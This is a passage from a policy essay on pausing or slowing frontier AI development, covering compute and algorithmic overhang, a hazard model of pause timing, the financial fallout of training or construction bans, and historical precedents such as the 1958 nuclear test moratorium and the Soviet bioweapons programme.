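| Large training runs only | Keep accumulating | Keep improving |
| Large training runs and production of AI chips | Stop accumulating | Keep improving |
| Large training runs and research on better methods | Keep accumulating | Improve slowly, if governments can enforce the ban |
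| All three | Stop accumulating | Improve slowly, if governments can enforce the ban |

The 2023 letter asked for the first kind. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap on chip production, which would limit the hardware overhang directly. The research bans in the draft treaty would limit both kinds of overhang. PauseAI wants similar bans but admits that governments would find methods harder to police than chips.

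Belrose adds that extra hardware makes existing models more useful. With cheaper chips, a model can try many approaches to a problem and check its own work. A ban on training therefore would not fully freeze capabilities, even if every developer obeyed it.

### How big the overhang could be now

Bogaart and colleagues put growth in chips at a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress in methods is harder to measure, and it comes from better data as well as better algorithms (Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*).

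Kaplan says better methods have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much compute, yet they can do far more than that increase alone would explain. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

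His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on methods, even if training runs hardly grow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, puts it at about sixfold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests 4.5-fold, after allowing for gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss does not capture. The 60-fold estimate mentioned earlier, from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, applies to matching a capability that somebody has already reached. One participant in the discussion of that analysis calculated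 16- to 26-fold for some capability levels and thought even that might be slightly high. A follower restarting after a pause could benefit from these faster rates, but a leader trying to reach a new capability could not rely on them.

Other estimates are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gave about a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

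But small experiments can understate the gains. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, but become more valuable as the runs grow. If a pause allowed only small experiments, researchers might collect methods whose full benefit appeared only after the restart. They also could not know beforehand which methods would work, so the jump would be hard to predict.

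If methods improve three- to sixfold a year and compute grows 2.5-fold, developers would restart after a one-year pause with the equivalent of 8 to 15 times as much compute, and after a two-year pause with 57 to 230 times as much. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because researchers would make slower progress without large training runs, and companies might order fewer chips if they were not allowed to train new models on them.

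### The trouble with partial bans

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that a ban on large training runs could backfire if it left out chips, methods and further training of existing models. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He feared that developers might find a way of improving models that technically escaped the ban, that governments might accept safeguards that only looked adequate, or that people might decide the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Once the pause ended, progress could be much faster than if there had been no pause, and the international race more intense.

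Data that Kaplan published in December show how developers could get around a ban on pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining. Comparisons between companies are rough, because they measure loss on different data. But a government that limited only pretraining would leave developers free to make large gains through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that such a limit might encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could create new alignment problems, according to Radar Digital.

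Limits on compute can miss dangerous models too. IT之家 reports that, according to McCandlish, rules with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, calls for publishing training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. One reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more compute.

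Karnofsky thought it would probably be good if the United States passed a law against training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day, even if it didn't limit chips or methods, provided the law was meant to last until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. Both pauses would let an overhang build up, but the second would be much more likely to end before anyone was ready.

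### Two sources of danger

A faster restart is not necessarily a more dangerous one. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, since a model has more chances to cause a catastrophe the longer people use it. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model that nobody yet understands. The total hazard in any month is

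[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is capability, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in Gan's model of rival countries, and *v* is how much capability the lab gains that month. The state hazard is *h*, the step hazard is *k*, and *S* is safety knowledge, as before. During a pause *v* is zero, so only the state hazard remains. In a slowdown the lab still takes every step, so the total step hazard is unchanged, but the lab spends longer at each level, which adds state hazard.

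Gan again assumes that a lab at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for the chance of catastrophe at full speed and divides the danger equally between the two kinds of hazard.

In this example, a lab spends half its compute on capability research, and its compute grows fourfold a year. If it waits a year before starting, the same research takes only one eighth of its compute (½ ÷ 4). The lab can then follow its original path at the original speed, a year late, and use the other seven eighths for safety research and customers. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the research would take about a fifth of the total. A pause can therefore build up a large stock of chips without causing a faster restart, as long as something stops the lab from using them all for capability research.

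If nothing prevents it, the lab goes back to spending half its compute on capability research after the pause. It then has four times as much research compute as it had at the same stage before, which in Gan's model doubles its speed at first. It completes 18 months of development in 11.2 months, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. It also passes through the upper half of the capability scale in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. When development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger lies in that half.

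### Early and late pauses

Gan isolates the effect of the faster restart by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The early models are fairly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting a year at the start adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. After the restart, the lab spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels, which removes 0.201 from the total. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, entirely because the lab moves faster after the pause.

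Pausing gets riskier as the AI improves. In Gan's model, a pause raises the total risk if it begins after month 12.8, when the lab is only about a third of the way up the capability scale. This is a problem for supporters of a surgical pause, who want to wait until AI is almost dangerous. But they want to use the pause to learn about safety, and this version of the model leaves out such learning. If researchers do learn at the rate Gan assumes elsewhere, and the lab then resumes its original path, a pause is still worthwhile if it begins by about month 16.

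The result for early pauses depends on the assumption that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the lab makes it. Belrose would reject this, because fast progress leaves people less time to test each model and correct its faults. If making the same gain twice as fast were twice as dangerous, the early pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78% on Gan's other numbers. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, and nobody knows whether it does.

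Gan's model also leaves out part of the overhang. Compute grows during the pause, but methods do not improve and existing AI systems do not become more capable. Including either improvement would make the restart faster or the wait more dangerous.

### How productive safety research would have to be

The case for a pause is much stronger if researchers use the time well. The AI Futures Project guesses that strict limits on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the result of a 12-month pause, and so estimates that a month of ordinary safety research would remove 8.3% of all later danger. At this rate, a lab would cut the risk to 15% if it paused for a year at the start, moved its capability research compute to safety, and then followed its original path.

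Gan then asks whether a regulator could make two promises together: that the hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month (about 1.6% for each of three companies), and that no capability arrives more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times.
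2. If the lab spent all its compute on safety, 20 times the usual share, Gan assumes that researchers would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them 17.2 months.
3. The lab has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the year's delay.
4. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as Gan's estimate (17.2 ÷ 30).

This minimum is too generous, because it leaves no compute for developing the model. Gan also finds a plan that works at 69%, in which the lab does only safety research for a year, then repeats its old path while spending all its spare compute on safety.

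| Later danger removed by a month of ordinary safety research | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.8% | No |
| 4.8% to 5.8% | Unknown |
| More than 5.8% | Yes, with a year of safety research first |

At the 5.8% threshold, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. If the lab returned to its usual safety share of 5% after the first year, research would have to be 8% more productive than Gan's estimate.

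The thresholds change little if development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18. They also stay the same if the starting risk is much lower than 75%, provided the regulator lowers the limit to match. The weak point is the productivity estimate, which Gan worked backwards from another group's guess. In the model, if safety research achieved nothing, even a slowdown that held capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

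### What researchers can learn while models stand still

Belrose expected safety research to be unproductive during a pause because she thought it was almost inseparable from work on capabilities. For example, researchers have made models both better behaved and more useful by training them on people's ratings of their answers. She also expected a pause to hinder safety research by requiring officials to check that each project did not accidentally improve capabilities.

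Amodei agrees that researchers had little to study in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Karnofsky thought researchers could learn a huge amount even from the models of 2023. Belrose's objection now depends on how soon researchers would run out of things to learn from current models, and on whether the lessons would apply to stronger ones.

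In Gan's model, the best time for a year-long pause is still the start if safety research becomes three times as productive by the top of the capability scale. If half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the top, the best start is month 2.1, but this is barely better than pausing immediately. If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So even if Belrose is right on both points, her argument may only support pausing later. However, this comparison assumes that safety research on the early models is as productive as Gan estimates, which Belrose doubts.

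The safety gained also depends on how the lab uses its chips. Researchers learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual when the lab moves its capability research compute to safety, but only half as fast when all the compute goes to customers. The AI Futures Project's stopgap ban, which would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, would therefore yield much less safety per month than a pause devoted to safety research.

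Even people who agree that current models are worth studying disagree about how long the work would take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

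In Gan's model, both views are possible. At the estimated productivity, researchers need at least 17.2 months to bring the final model under the limit. If they are only a quarter as productive, they need almost six years, far longer than any current estimate of America's lead over China.

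## What an abrupt stop would do to investors, companies and users

Companies have bought many of their AI chips with loans they expect to repay from a growing AI business, and the chips last only about five years. If a halt lasts for years while safety research continues, the loans will still come due, and some could go unpaid even if the halt makes AI safer.

### What companies have spent and borrowed

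At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. The 92% figure overstates what the United States would lose if the investment stopped, because the country imports much of the equipment, and spending on imports does not add to GDP. Exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the loss.

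The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. According to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026), the fund's economists think the AI boom is offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices. Their forecasts already assume that the boom will moderate, but not that it will stop.

Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now total more than $4 trillion, though not all of that is for AI. In a typical off-balance-sheet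 arrangement, a separate company borrows the money to build a data centre, and the cloud company signs a long lease or guarantees the debt. The cloud company's accounts therefore show less debt than it might have to pay.

Some of the financing is also circular, because some companies are each other's suppliers, customers and investors. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. It also owns shares in CoreWeave, and in 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia could at the same time lose sales, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for the unsold capacity.

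The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. If share prices fell severely, investors who lost money on AI shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their loans, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. Many governments already have large debts, so they could afford less help for the economy than in earlier crises. But the Bank found that recent falls in share prices had done little damage outside the stock market, and that the British financial system had been resilient.

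Earlier in November the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, named three things that could make AI investment a threat to financial stability: markets overvaluing the returns, profits arriving late, and the public losing trust (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). The Bank was not writing about a legal halt, but a halt would delay many of the expected profits and might prevent some altogether.

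### If training stops

AI companies spend money on training and earn it when people use the finished models. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, its customers could carry on as before. A ban on training would therefore greatly reduce AI companies' expenses without reducing their income, at least at first. An essay from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), suggests that a pause would suit these companies because they have spent enormous amounts on their existing models and need time to earn the money back.

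Chipmakers would lose income first, because developers would cancel orders for training chips. Companies that rent out computing power would lose income next. Chips that had been training models could be used to serve customers instead, but rents would fall because so many chips would become available at once.

The AI companies themselves would be hurt later. Investors value them for profits they expect many years from now, from models that do not exist yet. If those models were illegal, the companies' shares would fall and they would find it harder to raise money. The companies have also committed to buying computing for years ahead, assuming their revenue will keep growing. If one could not meet its commitments, a data-centre owner would lose a tenant and might then miss its loan payments. The Bank of England says these commitments could come under strain if expected AI revenue fell.

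A stop would hurt American AI companies more if it applied only to them, because Chinese rivals might match their models within six months to a year, giving customers less reason to pay American prices. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that stronger competition could reduce AI profits enough to cut investment and cause an abrupt market fall, even if AI made the economy more productive. Users could benefit from cheap models that were no longer being updated, even if the lenders who financed those models lost money.

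The biggest cloud companies' other businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, would do the most to limit the financial damage of an abrupt stop. These companies could absorb losses that would bankrupt a company that only rents out AI chips. A regulator could also let developers use their spare chips to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's stopgap ban.

### If construction stops

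A ban on building data centres, like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, would affect the wider economy sooner. Builders, electricians and the makers of chips, cooling equipment and transformers would lose orders within weeks. Lenders would be most exposed on half-finished sites, where companies have spent much of the money but have no tenant paying rent.

Leicht thinks such a ban would mean "a crash of the AI market". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expects the big cloud companies to do well if AI progress slows. He predicts in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) that they would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and earned more cash from those it already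 had.

Leicht and Luria could both be right, because a construction ban would hurt suppliers such as Nvidia, which depend on new orders, but help the owners of finished data centres. Those owners would face no new competitors, so they could raise prices for their tenants, including smaller AI companies that own no data centres.

Current economic conditions in the United States would also soften some of the damage. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to control inflation. Its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that the AI build-out was adding to inflation, and Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Chicago branch, warned that data-centre construction could overheat the economy (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026)). Stopping construction would ease some of that pressure. The Federal Reserve could then stop raising rates or cut them,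 which would help home buyers and other businesses to borrow. But lower rates would not quickly create new jobs for electricians in towns where the main project was a data centre.

### If people cannot use existing models

Few supporters of a halt want to ban existing models, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues expressly allows their use. But a government could order a shutdown in an emergency, and this would be the most disruptive of the three measures. AI companies would lose their income the same day. Data centres that run AI models would have no customers, and lenders would hold as security expensive chips that nobody could legally use for their main purpose.

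When the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, its customers could switch to its other models or to a competitor's. In a general shutdown, customers would have no such alternative. A company that uses AI to write software or answer customers would have to return to its old methods, and it might no longer have enough staff who knew them. A public office that uses a language model to sort applications would build up a backlog. A shutdown that covered only general-purpose models would leave some services unaffected, such as the specialised software that hospitals in England use to read stroke patients' brain scans.

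The Bank of England already worries that a single fault could disrupt many financial firms together, because they depend on the same technologies and providers. Banks prepare for the failure of one supplier, but a legal shutdown would affect every supplier at once.

A shutdown meant to stop a dangerous AI might also harm security by making it easier for people to misuse less capable models. Companies now use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 this way. Law-abiding firms would lose that help, while criminals could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The Bank notes that people can easily remove the safeguards from such models.

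A shutdown would also do more damage the later it came. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, estimates that AI will eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs, and says that some of this is already happening. An office that started using AI last year can probably manage without it now, but may not be able to in ten years.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre: $3 billion of its own money on the building and power supply, and $7 billion of borrowed money on chips. The example uses these round figures:

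- The chips last five years.
- The loan charges 9% interest, and the company repays it in five equal yearly payments of $1.8 billion.
- Electricity, staff and maintenance cost $0.5 billion a year.
- The data centre earns $3.2 billion in its first year.

The company therefore needs $2.3 billion a year to cover its costs. If models keep improving, we assume that its revenue falls by 5% a year, because newer chips draw some customers away although demand for computing keeps growing. If governments freeze models at today's level after the first year, we assume it falls by 15% a year, because nobody rents the chips for training and customers pay less for models that no longer improve.

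| What happens after the first year | Revenue over five years | Result after running costs and debt payments |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving | $14.5 billion | $3.0 billion left for the owner |
| Models are frozen | $11.9 billion | $0.4 billion left for the owner |
| No one can build more data centres, so revenue stays level | $16.0 billion | $4.5 billion left for the owner |
| No one may use AI models | $3.2 billion | $5.8 billion of the loan still unpaid |

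If models keep improving, the owner gets its $3 billion back in five years and still has the building. If models are frozen, the owner loses most of that money, but the lenders might lose nothing. Under a freeze, revenue covers the bills until the end of the third year, then falls short by about $1 billion over the last two years. The owner can cover the shortfall if it has saved its earlier surplus of $1.3 billion. If it has already paid the surplus to shareholders, the lenders face a default, though not until about three years after the freeze began.

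The margin is thin, because if revenue fell by more than about 17% a year, even an owner that had saved every surplus could not repay the whole loan. At 20% a year, it would be about $0.7 billion short. Rents would fall faster if chip factories kept delivering during the freeze. If governments stopped chip production as well, the old chips would face less competition and might earn enough to repay the loan easily.

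A long-term contract could protect the owner by requiring a tenant to pay whether or not it used the chips, but this would only move the loss to the tenant. A cloud company with other income could probably pay, while an AI company that was losing money might not. The $4 trillion of debts and commitments includes many such promises.

### What markets did in the autumn

Investors had several chances in 2026 to react to a possible slowdown.

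| Date | Main news | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | AI leaders call for slower development | −0.56% | −0.48% |
| 5 November | Fear of limits on data centres after the midterms | −5.5% | −4.4% |
| 19 November | Fear of higher interest rates | −2.25% | −2.02% |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a speed limit and reveals a training delay | +1.45% | +0.65% |

The September fall was small overall but uneven. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and the chipmaker AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10% in Tokyo, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix fell more than 6% (凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026)). But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. Like Luria, investors seem to have thought that a slowdown would hurt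 chipmakers much more than the companies that buy chips.

Other bad news arrived the same day. Oil was above $105 a barrel, bond yields were rising and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, because no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, their competitors would keep spending and use the time to catch up. A halt that bound everyone would prevent this.

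November's fall in share prices is better evidence about the effects of a construction stop. On 5 November the main American indexes had their worst day since April 2025, and seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Investors feared that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centres. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity America expected to add in 2028.

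Lenders also became worried. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. This happened before any new governor had taken office or paused a project. A company that looks more likely to default has to pay more for its next loan, which is how trouble would spread through the chain described above.

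The election may not explain the whole fall. Share prices had risen the day after the vote, when investors already knew that the Democrats had won. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, describes the rise as a record for the period. Chip shares had also already fallen 20% from their peak by the time of the election. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, attributes this to borrowing costs, ageing equipment, uncertain returns and companies spending more cash than they earned.

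On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic's shares rose more than 15%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits* (2026). The rise suggests that a six-week delay did not frighten shareholders, but it does not show that investors like pacing. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and they had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)).

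The share price changes on these days can't show how much a binding halt would cost, because prices also depend on how likely investors think a halt is. Suppose investors believed that a halt would cut the Nasdaq in half. Even if nothing else had affected prices, a fall of 0.56% would then mean that they had raised their estimate of a halt's probability by only about one percentage point, and a fall of 5.5% would mean about 11 points. A halt could therefore be very costly even if the prospect of one had caused only small falls.

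### How bad could a crash be?

The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimates that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would cut global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% this year, so a shock of that size would leave about 2.7%, a slowdown rather than a global recession.

Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a much larger fall, on the scale of the dot-com crash of 2000, would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth and over $15 trillion held by foreign investors. Americans would then spend less, which would cut US economic growth by about two percentage points, from 2.3% to near zero.

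The two estimates differ mainly because Gopinath assumed a much bigger fall in share prices. The IMF gave some reason to expect a smaller fall when it estimated in January that American shares might be overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com boom, because companies' earnings were stronger this time.

In both scenarios, investors lose confidence but companies remain free to build and train. A legal halt could be worse. After an ordinary crash, lower interest rates and cheaper chips eventually lead companies to invest again, but a ban would prevent that. Investors would also not know when the ban would end, so they could not tell whether an idle data centre was worth keeping. A halt could be milder in other ways, since a government that planned one could lend money to solvent companies or support workers before it began. The size of the shock would depend heavily on what the halt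 covered, and a ban on training alone would leave companies with far more income than a ban on use.

Some of these losses could happen without a halt. In the third week of November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, mostly over fears about interest rates, though no government had restricted AI. If AI investment is going to disappoint investors, a halt would bring forward a crash that was already likely, and not all of the damage would be additional. People would probably blame the halt for all of it, so the distinction might make little political difference.

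### What advance notice would change

A gradual limit would give companies time to repay loans, finish half-built sites and cancel projects they had not begun. In the example above, a ban on using AI after one year leaves $5.8 billion of the loan unpaid. Two more years' notice would reduce that to $3.2 billion. A hospital or a bank could use those two years to find ways to work without AI.

Notice would protect shareholders much less, because share prices fall when investors learn of a limit, not when it takes effect. Lenders might also refuse new loans as soon as they heard the announcement, which would stop some projects almost as suddenly as a ban without notice. Developers would have a reason to rush to finish their biggest training runs before the deadline. If the limit was a response to an immediate danger, the government might not be able to wait two years.

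Slowing development without halting it would avoid most of these problems. Under Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, companies could still train models, build data centres and serve their customers, so revenue would continue but grow later than investors had hoped. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027 and to raise it from more parts of the financial system. If that happens, a sudden stop in a year's time would put more loans at risk than one today.

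## What happened when other technologies were slowed or stopped

Governments and scientists have slowed or stopped several technologies before, some overnight and some over decades. Six cases are especially useful for thinking about AI. Three depended on cooperation between rival countries: the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, the ban on biological weapons, and the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The other three, which did not, were the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, a pause in American funding for some virus research, and Germany's exit from nuclear power. Like the past bans that Barnett collected, these cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often restraint works, but they do suggest why it holds or fails.

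### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people in many countries grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what happened next, using declassified American documents. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer scientists from both sides studied how to monitor a ban and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. The moratorium began on 31 October, when the three countries opened talks on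 a permanent ban.

The moratorium had no inspectors. Each country relied on its own instruments, whose readings could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later 8 to 10, while the Soviets would usually accept no more than three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". New American data also suggested, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to detect than the scientists had thought. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system because a fair chance of detection would discourage cheating, but conservative senators insisted on a foolproof one.

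At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume nuclear testing if it gave notice, so the moratorium rested only on each side's stated intentions. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded more than 40 bombs in about two months. The U.S. Department of State's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the first week of the tests, judged that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, but that work on the test sites had been under way for many months.

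The Americans began underground tests within about two weeks. They did not resume atmospheric tests, which their weapons scientists considered essential, until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. President Kennedy explained the delay in a televised address (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He said a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In Gan's model of a mutual pause, answering a breakout just two months late made cooperation end much sooner.

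The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests each year:

| 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

France, which had not joined the moratorium, conducted all three tests in 1960. The 1958 figure includes a rush to test before the moratorium began. Tests averaged 63 a year from 1959 to 1962, more than in any single year before 1958, so the moratorium seems to have postponed tests without reducing their number. Some of the rebound was political. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that British officials were very reluctant to resume testing and did so mainly to support the United States.

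In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could check compliance without entering each other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, according to a tentative official study. But it allowed underground tests, which became routine and account for 1,528 of the 2,056 tests ever counted. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Neither Russia nor the United States had tested again by October 2025, although the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force. A moratorium can evidently last for decades on a weak legal basis once both sides have less to gain from breaking it.

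### The biological weapons ban

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US Congress that the United States and the Soviet Union removed two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. Countries signed the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

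The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By 1990 it had tested 13 disease agents for use as weapons, and its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, officials blamed contaminated meat, refused to let independent scientists investigate, and admitted the accident only 13 years later.

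Western governments learned the scale of the programme from the director of one of its main laboratories, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in little more than a year to close the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and agreed to let foreign experts visit the military sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

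*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives distrust as one important reason the Soviets expanded their biological weapons programme just as the Americans gave theirs up. Soviet officials visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, when its conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and were unimpressed. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work had continued in secret. An American double agent had fed Moscow that story as disinformation until 1971, although Leitenberg doubts that it affected the decision. Soviet biologists had their own motive, because their field had fallen behind and military money was a way to bring genetic engineering into the country.

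Distrust does not fully explain it, since senior intelligence officers probably knew that the Americans had stopped. The United States also gave up less under the treaty than it appears to have. Its officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and both countries had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

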